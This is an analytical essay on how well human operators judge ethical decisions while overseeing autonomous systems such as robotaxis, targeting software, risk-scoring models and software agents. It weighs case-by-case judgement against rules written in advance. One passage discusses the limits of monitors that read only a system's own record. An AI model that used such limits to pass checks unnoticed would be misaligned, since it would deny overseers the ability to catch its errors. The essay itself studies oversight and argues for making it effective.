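# How reliable human ethical judgement is when autonomous systems are in use, and what could replace it

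## The ethical decisions people make while autonomous systems run

Before US forces strike a target that software has helped to find, an officer has to approve it. The officer looks at a point on a digital map, the intelligence about it and a suggested weapon, and decides whether the military may destroy what is there and perhaps kill the people close by. People make comparable decisions wherever they work alongside autonomous systems, which are machines or programs, such as driverless cars, that select and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Targeting software often only recommends actions, but the officer who relies on it is in much the same position as a person who advises a driverless car, because in both cases a machine has done most of the work and the person must make a choice that could get somebody hurt. An operator is the person who approves, advises, corrects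 or stops such a system while it is in use.

Governments rely heavily on human operators. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot remove (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Requiring a person's involvement does not settle how that person should decide, or whether people decide well enough to justify this reliance.

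A decision is an ethical one when it imposes or permits harm, allocates a benefit or burden, or sets one person's claim against another's. Much of what operators do involves none of these. Approving a strike imposes harm. Choosing which families a child-welfare agency will investigate allocates a burden and, for some children, protection. Letting a robotaxi stop in a cycle lane sets a passenger's convenience against a cyclist's safety. Some ethical decisions look purely technical. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a robotaxi that encounters an odd arrangement of traffic cones and sends a person a question about which lane they close. The question is factual, but a careless answer could endanger any road workers behind the cones.

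### Four settings

The question about the cones is an example of remote assistance, which is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. Waymo's agents see live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what its sensors have detected, and they can rewind the feeds. They answer questions, mark lanes as closed or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car's software can reject their suggestions. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, and they don't watch the cars between requests.

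Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its specialists can only advise, and that a truck that gets no response to a request will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, compares seven companies and says that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so nobody outside the companies knows how many such decisions people make.

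People have little time to make any of these decisions. Waymo told Markey in its letter that its agents answer requests within seconds on average, and the company assesses them on handling time as well as correctness. Emergencies take longer. When a Waymo car needed moving at the scene of a shooting, a police officer in contact with the company's staff switched off the automated driving and drove the car into a garage. The whole episode lasted under three minutes, according to the company's account in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

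Approving military targets involves many more people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out the US process in six steps. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A weapons specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences of various strikes, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. The Maven Smart System software now compresses several of these steps. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describes how commanders can use it to generate lists of targets by type, rank them by importance and choose a strike package by clicking on a screen.

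The gain in speed is large. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a US Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. A think-tank report quoted in 2024 by C4ISRNET, a military technology outlet, said the ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which would leave under four seconds for each if taken one at a time. In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to White House figures cited by Klare, an average of about one every four minutes. Many staff shared the work, so we can't tell from this average how long anyone spent on a given target, but together reviewers had to sustain that pace. The pace may well rise. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon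 approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to wider use of AI in designating targets.

A child-welfare screener reads an allegation, the family's records and a statistical model's risk score, then decides whether to send an investigator. A judge may see a similar score when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. These reviewers have minutes or hours, depending on the caseload, and often know the person concerned only through a file. Time can still run short. In a workshop exercise described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or roughly 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer in turn, and found this ineffective and frustrating. No student's grade was at stake, but anyone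 who reviews a long queue of scores also has to choose between checking them all briefly and checking some of them thoroughly.

Software agents create the most ordinary version of the problem. These are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out a task by issuing commands, such as editing files or sending email. The program pauses before some commands and shows the user a permission request containing the proposed command and sometimes a line of explanation. The user can typically allow the command once, allow all commands of that kind from then on, or refuse. There may be no deadline, but the user is busy with something else, has already approved many harmless requests, and may not notice that this one would delete a colleague's work or send a patient's details to the wrong address.

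### When the person acts

Operators can be involved at different points. In the tightest arrangement, which military writers call having a human "in the loop", a person approves each action. In a looser one, with a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition in which this person can override what the robots do. Official US categories are similar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, they are based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. The categories may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026, described in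 CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, ordered an update within 90 days to the directive that defines them.

People can also set policy in advance, deciding where, when and against what the system may act, and then take no part in its individual actions. DiNapoli's definitions place the human "out of the loop" when a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human input. A commentary in War on the Rocks rejects "loop" language, arguing that it implies a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. It holds that people exercise their judgement when they authorise force, before deploying the weapon. Both descriptions can be true of the same missile. They differ over whether a judgement made in advance about a class of situations counts as a judgement about what the missile later hits. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, says the central question of command is when people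 exercise their judgement.

Working arrangements often mix these forms. At May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, agents can suggest or approve driving choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, so a policy covers routine driving and a person decides the exceptions. A computer user who clicks "always allow" turns an approval into a policy, perhaps without meaning to. At Waymo, the car's software selects the cases that reach agents, so they neither approve each action nor monitor the driving. If the software misreads a scene without detecting any ambiguity, the case never reaches a person.

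Gaube and colleagues add that oversight extends well beyond the moment a system acts. A radiologist can correct an AI-written report in real time, a developer can study months of outputs and retrain the model to prevent errors in later reports, and a compliance officer can order that retraining. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four things any overseer needs: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. A broken stop button removes the power to change what happens. A shift spent watching a fleet of cars that almost never err can weaken self-control, because even a conscientious watcher's attention wanders.

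### Four ways to decide one case

How people decide is separate from when they act. An invented case illustrates the main methods of deciding. A delivery robot is travelling along a shopping street when one of its wheel motors starts to fail. It can roll a few more metres, and the repair crew is twenty minutes away. The only two spots within reach that are clear of traffic are the foot of a wheelchair ramp and the pavement in front of a fire exit. The robot sends its camera feed to an operator, who has to choose which one to block.

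Under case-by-case judgement, she chooses whichever option seems better, with no fixed criteria or order of steps. She sees nobody near the ramp, assumes the shop behind the exit is full, and sends the robot to the ramp. A colleague looking at the same picture might imagine a wheelchair user stranded in the road and choose the exit, and neither of them would have broken an instruction.

An explicit rule states in advance what must or must not be done under given conditions. "Never stop in front of a fire exit" gives the operator an immediate answer, but the answer is the same even when the shop is closed and empty and a man in a wheelchair is waiting at the ramp. If the company also has a rule that says "never block a wheelchair ramp", the two rules conflict, and the operator must use her own judgement unless someone has ranked them.

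A pre-specified procedure fixes the steps the operator takes to reach a decision but can leave the outcome open. The company might require her to phone the shop and have a second operator choose independently. If the two operators disagree or a minute passes, the robot goes to the ramp by default. In every case that runs out of time, this default works exactly like a rule. Aurora's trucks have this kind of default and pull over when no one answers.

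Structured criteria are a fixed list of considerations that the operator must assess separately before making an overall decision. For the robot, the list might cover how badly someone could be hurt, how likely that is within twenty minutes, how many people it would affect, and whether they have another way round. She may well judge that the blocked exit could cause more serious harm but that the blocked ramp is more likely to cause harm. She has to consider both, but the choice is still hers. If the company also gave each item a fixed weight and set a cut-off for the total, the criteria would become a rule.

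### Ways of going wrong

The operator may make a mistake of fact, for instance if the "fire exit" was a stockroom door or the shop was empty. She may know all the relevant facts but make a mistake of moral weighing, such as blocking the ramp to spare her employer a fine while a wheelchair user sits in the traffic. Or she may make a mistake of procedure, such as skipping the telephone call, which is a mistake even if her choice turns out well.

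Each kind of mistake takes different evidence to prove. Someone can look at the door and check a log to see whether she made the call. A mistake of weighing is harder to prove because doing so requires a standard for the right weighing, and thoughtful people disagree about the standard.

Real incidents tend to combine different kinds of mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records a remote agent's wrong answer about whether a school bus had its signals on, which was on its face a mistake of fact. The US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 seems to have involved at least two kinds. According to Defense One, military intelligence had apparently missed that the building, once part of a neighbouring base, had been fenced off years before. That is a mistake of fact. Central Command then apparently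 failed to validate the data, a mistake of procedure. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone weighed the lives of schoolchildren wrongly, since nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school.

Research on operators also mixes factual mistakes with mistakes in weighing ethical considerations. An experiment that counts how often people overlook a machine's wrong output mostly measures factual mistakes, while a survey that asks people about the same dilemma twice measures how consistently they weigh those considerations. A good result in one type of study is therefore weak evidence about what the other type measures.

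Errors can also follow patterns across many decisions. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, as when operators regularly favour whichever option avoids a complaint to the company. Noise is unwanted variation among judgements of the same case, between people or within one person over time, and researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, despite available evidence to the contrary. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House fears this tendency could make target approval "a mere formality".

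There are three main views of how operators should decide. The first is that a capable person should judge each case as it comes, because situations vary more than any rulebook can allow for. The second is that people should write the rules beforehand, when there is time to debate them, and the person or system present should apply them. The third is that a person should stay involved in the decision but follow set criteria and procedures. The disagreement is partly about values, such as whether someone facing harm is owed a human decision, but much of it is about how people and rules perform, which can be tested.

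## The case for a person judging each case

The oldest argument for letting a person judge each case is that nobody can write down in advance everything that will matter. Aristotle argued that legislators have to write laws in general terms, which handle some cases badly, and that a judge must then decide as the legislators would have if they had known of the case. Later writers have added arguments about fairness to individuals, responsibility, and what a person can understand of a scene. Some of these arguments call for much less than a human decision in every case.

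### What written principles miss

The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that people can act consistently without following a principle that anyone could state. He drew on Wittgenstein's example of a pupil whose teacher tells him to keep adding two. After 1000, the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, sincerely believing that he is carrying on as before. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil could misunderstand the explanation too. Most people write 1002 because they share a sense of what counts as carrying on in the same way, and no formula guarantees that they will share it. McDowell thought that if even addition depends on a shared sense of this kind, we shouldn't expect kindness or fairness to rest on a code. However carefully someone wrote such a code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike its own author as wrong.

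Jonathan Dancy, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) and earlier work, offered an explanation of why codes don't settle every case. He argued that the same fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to her, but if she stole it from a library, Dancy holds, the borrower has no reason at all to return it to her. The operator with the failing delivery robot could face the same difficulty. The fact that a wheelchair ramp is empty is normally a reason to stop the robot there, but it is a reason not to if the ramp is empty because a wheelchair user has just gone inside and will soon want to leave.

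Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge object in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that reasons can vary in this way and still fit a principle, because a principle can include its own exceptions, such as "return what you borrow unless the lender stole it". Dancy's defenders can reply that the exceptions have exceptions and that nobody could finish the list. That seems plausible for morality as a whole, but it is less convincing for an operator who has two places to leave a robot, where a short list might cover nearly every case. An incomplete rule is still worth having if it goes wrong less often, or less badly, than the person who would otherwise decide.

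Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied the argument to weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argued that if moral judgement isn't a matter of applying a list of rules, engineers can't program it into a weapon that way. Because this argument depends on what machines can do, they added another, meant to hold even if a weapon chose its targets flawlessly. They imagined a racist who longs to kill members of some ethnic group, enlists in a just war against them, and obeys every rule. Something seems wrong with sending him, even though he kills only people he may permissibly kill, because he doesn't kill them for the reasons that make it permissible. They held that an autonomous weapon doesn't act for those reasons either. But civilians near the target might well prefer the flawless weapon to a well-meaning soldier who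 makes mistakes. The argument also counts against some human approvals, since an officer who clicks "approve" out of habit isn't acting for the right reasons.

The claim about programming is strongest against machines that follow written instructions. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, extend it to systems that learn from data. They argue that if people's ability to respond to situations were codifiable, engineers could have coded it into the systems already, and probably would have. But a machine can learn a skill from examples even when nobody can write down the rules for it, as with recognising faces. Wood and Rebera also contend that no one could train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. The same is true of training an officer, though an officer also brings a lifetime of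 experience from outside the job.

They are more persuasive about the difference between a target that soldiers may attack and one that they should. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The laws of war didn't protect the man, but Orwell couldn't see him as a Fascist at that moment. A system built to identify lawful targets would have detected nothing to set him apart from any other enemy soldier.

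McDowell was describing a virtuous person, however, and the operator on shift may not be one. Wood and Rebera limit their argument to people with well-developed character and judgement who know at least the essentials of how the system works. They suggest treating judgement as a resource that people can use up, and they allow that even experienced people may need rules when they can't see what to do. An organisation that relies on this argument therefore has to select and train suitable people and leave them enough time and energy to judge.

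Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, agree that rules can't supply everything but draw a narrower conclusion. A monitor that reads only a system's own record can't distinguish between two runs that leave identical records, even if one has gone wrong. For example, a made-up bibliography entry can look exactly like a real one, and only a search of the literature will expose it. The missing information has to come from outside the record, but a database can often provide it. In their view, people are indispensable for setting and revising the system's goals, but engineers can automate routine checks after validating them.

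Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart checks can be. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that every earlier step was, then a run of *L* steps is entirely correct with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. To keep that figure at or above a target τ, the run can have at most ln τ / ln *p* steps, rounded down. With illustrative values of 0.95 for *p* and 0.5 for τ, the limit is 13 steps. A strike may need a check before every action, because nobody can undo it and a tolerable target would be far above 0.5. In much other work, a system can run for many steps between checks, even if the judgement a person uses at each check can't be codified.

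### What individuals can claim

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns defends human involvement on grounds of individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each person's case on its own merits rather than generalise from other cases. A statistical model does generalise. For example, it gives a family a high risk score because families with similar records came to harm. Even an accurate score describes those similar families rather than this particular one. Binns concludes that only human judgement can provide individual justice. This would explain why someone might reasonably object to an automated decision even after learning that the machine makes fewer mistakes than a person.

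People generalise too, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A screener who finds a mother's explanation evasive is drawing on memories of other evasive people. But the screener can also consider facts that the database has no field for, such as a grandmother having moved in last week. Individual justice therefore seems to need a decision-maker who will hear whatever the person puts forward and can change the decision because of it. A screener who sees only the file that the model saw, and has a minute to read it, can do little of this.

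A deeper difficulty is noise, the variation between people's judgements of the same case. Two screeners could read a family's file with equal care, and one might send an investigator while the other doesn't. The family would get individual attention either way, but the outcome would depend on which screener was on shift.

The US Supreme Court faced a version of this problem with the death penalty. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) it set aside death sentences that juries had imposed with little guidance, and Justice Potter Stewart compared receiving one to being struck by lightning. North Carolina responded by making the sentence mandatory for first-degree murder, which removed the juries' inconsistency. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) the Court struck down that law, partly because it left no room to consider the individual defendant. On the same day, it upheld a Georgia law that required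 juries to find at least one listed aggravating circumstance before they could choose death.

A somewhat noisy assessor can still deliver individual justice. We should expect some disagreement when thoughtful people look closely at hard cases. But if outcomes vary more with the assessor than with the facts, the decision mostly reflects who made it, and it is hard to call that an assessment of the person's own case. Whether real operators are that noisy has to be measured.

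The argument also fits some settings better than others. A defendant facing detention has a strong claim to individual assessment. The law of war, by contrast, generally lets soldiers attack enemy combatants because of their status, without assessing what each has done.

### Someone to answer for the harm

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a sufficiently autonomous weapon would leave nobody we could fairly blame for a war crime. Its programmers couldn't have predicted the choice, its commander didn't make it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. If a person approves each strike, there seems to be someone to blame. The same idea underlies "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025). Liu and Xu treat control as the basis for allocating responsibility, and hold that accountability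 breaks down when people give up control completely.

One reply is that an institution can be held responsible for a system without anyone judging each case. Li and colleagues cite a dispute in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Holding the institution responsible is enough in a dispute over a fare, but it may not be enough when someone has died, because the victim's family may want a person who made the decision and can be made to explain it.

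A more troubling objection is that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control panel light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water, and much of the blame fell on them. Ben Green has criticised legal requirements for human oversight partly because they can shift accountability in this way.

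In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much responsibility operators themselves feel, analysing results from 274 of the 280 people they recruited online. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a self-flying delivery drone. In each video, a problem such as bad weather arose and a sound signalled that control was passing to the participant. Ten seconds later six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the others, a simulated AI system greyed out supposedly unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible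 for the crash of the drone."

People with only one action available felt significantly less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups didn't differ significantly. The single-action group also reported less understanding of the crash and less causal influence over it. Yet they decided fastest and made the best decisions, which is unsurprising because the only action left was the right one. Cutting the options from six to two didn't detectably improve accuracy. The support therefore improved performance only where it also removed the choice that made people feel responsible. The number of options didn't affect how responsible people thought the developer was. According to the paper's abstract, the same was true for the AI system, but the paper's results show a significant difference in the AI system's perceived responsibility between the groups with one option and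 six.

The ratings came from people without specialist training, in a simulation with nothing at stake, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. In the final round, no available action could have prevented the crash, but people who had been given a choice still held themselves more responsible. Some may have been thinking of earlier crashes that were their fault. Even so, the result suggests that an organisation could give operators a choice between useless options and find them willing to accept the blame. The responsibility argument holds only if the operator could have changed the outcome and knew enough to do so. If either condition fails, putting a person in the position provides someone to blame, but nobody is properly responsible.

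### Context and intent

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, draws on his own mistake to argue for human judgement. In August 2009, his platoon had been fighting in the mountains of Afghanistan for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

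He accepts that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude, but he objects to letting them decide in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. Soldiers interpret such scenes by inferring intent and reading social cues, whereas in his view "AI computes; it does not judge." This is partly a claim about what AI can do, so it needs retesting as AI improves.

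His own story is an odd example for that claim. He was on the ground with experienced soldiers and every source of information agreed, but none of this revealed the mistake. The episode better supports his view of responsibility, because he had real authority, used it, and answered for the result. It also suggests that judgement can do little when all the evidence points the same wrong way.

Stanislav Petrov is the standard example of human judgement succeeding. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds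 for launches. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, but his judgement clearly reduced the danger.

Petrov's single success shows that a person can reject a machine's false alarm under extreme pressure, but it is very weak evidence of how often people will. If officers in his position rejected only one false alarm in twenty, there would still have been a 5% chance of a success that night, so by the usual statistical standard his case rules out only success rates below about 5%. Even that overstates the evidence, because the case became famous for its good outcome. An officer who dismissed every alarm, including real ones, would also have rejected this one, so the case doesn't show that officers can tell false alarms from real ones.

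Petrov's own account adds to the doubt. He later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty, and he told the BBC that his colleagues, who unlike him had only military training, would have reported an attack. If so, the outcome depended on who was on duty, much as it did for the family with two screeners. His reasons would also have fitted on a checklist: the size of the attack, the reliability of the sensor, and confirmation from a second source. Nobody seems to have given him that checklist, and working it out in minutes took good judgement, but a later officer could use it without needing the same judgement.

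### How the law adopts the view

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives overseers the power to judge individual cases (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers must supply a high-risk system so that overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation". The article doesn't require them to review every output, and it generally leaves open how they should decide. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Faas and colleagues argue that giving an overseer only a pseudo-choice shouldn't satisfy the Act.

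None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most of the systems, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them a few days before that. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice. They will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

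The amendments don't change the wording of Article 14, but they narrow its scope. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can limit the oversight requirements for some products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. Article 14 also won't apply directly to products on a separate list that includes cars and aircraft. The Act excludes purely military systems. Its oversight requirement may therefore protect a defendant who is given a risk score, but it doesn't directly cover a cyclist near a robotaxi or a family near a military target.

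The main text for US weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January that year. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" had not changed from the 2012 version and was central to the American position in United Nations talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing an opportunity to clarify ambiguities in the earlier text.

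The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each target. Much of the judgement the directive requires comes earlier. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Some systems are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks by hitting objects such as incoming missiles. In those attacks, a person would have little time to consider each target.

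Congress may put more detail into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would ban autonomy and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but wouldn't ban AI from nuclear targeting. The ban, as worded, also doesn't seem to cover a warning system like the one that misled Petrov's command centre.

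## The case for rules written in advance

Much of the judgement that the Pentagon's directive requires takes place before anyone uses the weapon. People who favour written rules would handle most ethical decisions the same way. While there is time to think, they would settle what a car, a drone or its operator must do, so that only applying the rule is left to the moment of action.

One reason to write rules in advance is that the people writing them have time to think. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, observe that people programming a machine make decisions in a much calmer setting than a human operator, who may be under "extreme time stress". We forgive a driver who has half a second to react and swerves the wrong way, but Menon and Alexander suggest that the public may expect more of an engineer who spent months deciding how a car should swerve.

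People can also inspect written rules. A delivery company could test the rule "never block a wheelchair ramp" against ten thousand recorded stops, find the stops where it leads to a bad result, and rewrite the rule before any robot uses it. The company could test an operator on the same recordings, but she might answer differently next month. A neural network trained on driving data is also fixed before use, and engineers can test it, but they can't read the network to find out what the car will do beside a fire exit.

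### When it pays to decide beforehand

Lawyers call a speed limit a rule, because legislators set it before anyone drives. They call a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between them as a question of when to work out the law's content. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone has to predict what it requires or apply it to a case. The more often a law is used, the stronger the case for a rule, because legislators write it once and it saves time for everyone who uses it.

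Suppose a rule takes 300 hours longer to write than a vague instruction to "use good judgement", but saves nine minutes per case. It makes up the extra time after 2,000 cases. If each of Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars met the situation once a week, that would take about five days. A rule for a situation that arises once a decade would never make up the time. By this reasoning, rules are much better suited to questions about traffic cones than to decisions about striking an unfamiliar building.

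The courts in Kaplow's analysis, however, can take months to decide what was reasonable, while an operator may have only a few seconds. If hurried judgement is likely to be poor, a rule may be worth writing even for a rare emergency.

Kaplow also separated the timing of a decision from its complexity. Rules written in advance and judgements made afterwards can each be crude or detailed, although people often complain that rules cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should. "Never stop in front of a fire exit unless the building is closed and empty" is still a rule, even with its exception. But writing rules in this much detail means working through many situations that may never occur. Dancy's point about exceptions to exceptions applies here too. Rule-writers can always add another exception, but at some stage it isn't worth their time.

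### Treating like cases alike

A rule would also help the family whose outcome depended on which screener was on shift. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Governing by Algorithm* (2022) that algorithms eliminate noise, and so prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) describes his comparison of a noisy court to a lottery.

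Sunstein draws on a study of bail decisions in New York City by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would break the terms of their release. According to the Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), the strictest judges, using the algorithm, could have achieved a 75.8% larger reduction in crime while jailing the same number of people, or the same reduction while jailing 48.2% as many. "Crime" in the study mainly meant failing to appear in court. These figures are estimates, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Sunstein attributes part of the gap to judges giving too much weight to the current charge, which led them to release some high-risk defendants accused of minor offences.

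Removing noise can reduce total error even if it adds some bias. Mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose judges overestimate risk by 2 points on average, and their estimates for the same defendant have a standard deviation of 3 points. Their mean squared error is 4 + 9 = 13. An algorithm with no noise would do better if its bias were below about 3.6 points, nearly twice the judges' bias. But its errors would all be in the same direction, and if they disadvantaged one group of defendants, that group could reasonably object even though total error had fallen. Sunstein accepts that algorithms can encode discrimination but thinks properly built ones still hold great promise.

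Mills (2023) argues in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society* that Sunstein's theoretical position is largely right but needs important empirical and technical qualifications. One practical problem is that the algorithm depends on facts that people record. If two screeners look at the same home and only one records "unstable housing", the algorithm will give the family two different scores. The agency must also decide which score triggers a visit from an investigator. Until it sets a binding cut-off, it has a consistent prediction but no rule, and its screeners' decisions can be as inconsistent as before.

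### A check before a weapon fires

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to put rules of war into a machine when he designed an "ethical governor" in the 2000s. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. According to Just Security's *Ronald C. Arkin*, its constraints would come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement.

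The governor first turns sensor data and maps into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then checks the proposed attack against every active prohibition. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it and reports the reason. Even an attack that breaks no prohibition must satisfy at least one obligation, such as a mission order to engage enemy convoys, before the machine can fire.

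The governor checks proportion only after this. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches the possible release points for the one expected to cause the least death and damage. A table sets how much harm to civilians and their property is acceptable for a target of a given military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. If even the best release point exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if none is suitable, it blocks the attack. The search stops once an effective weapon falls within the limit, even if a weaker one would have endangered fewer people, so the procedure does not always minimise harm.

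Arkin's team demonstrated the design on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. No prohibition covered those people, and the table allowed a low level of harm. The hardest moral question in the scenario was whether destroying the convoy justified risking their lives. The governor's decision rested on values that the team had made up for the demonstration and that nobody had argued for.

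Arkin's case for building such a system rests partly on how soldiers behave. In 2006 a US Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines serving in Iraq. About one in ten reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it wasn't necessary. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that all noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. More than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely as those with low levels to report mistreating civilians.

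Arkin inferred that much wrongdoing in war comes from anger, fear and exhaustion, which a robot doesn't have. A robot also has no need to protect itself, so it can wait for better information when a frightened soldier would shoot. He claimed only that robots could come to break the laws of war less often than people do, not that they would be perfect.

The survey supports the part of this argument about people, but it has no data on robots. The troops surveyed met Iraqi civilians face to face, and much of what they admitted to, such as kicking a man or smashing his furniture, didn't involve a decision about whether to fire. An officer who approves targets on a screen may be tired or careless, but probably isn't enraged at the people on the map. The survey is therefore weak evidence on whether a governor would do that officer's job better.

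Rules written in advance also depend on the machine correctly identifying its targets. Arkin assumed that machines would eventually be able to identify targets accurately, and designed the governor to act on that information. A rule against attacking schools wouldn't have saved the girls at the school in Minab, because the building was apparently still listed as part of a military base.

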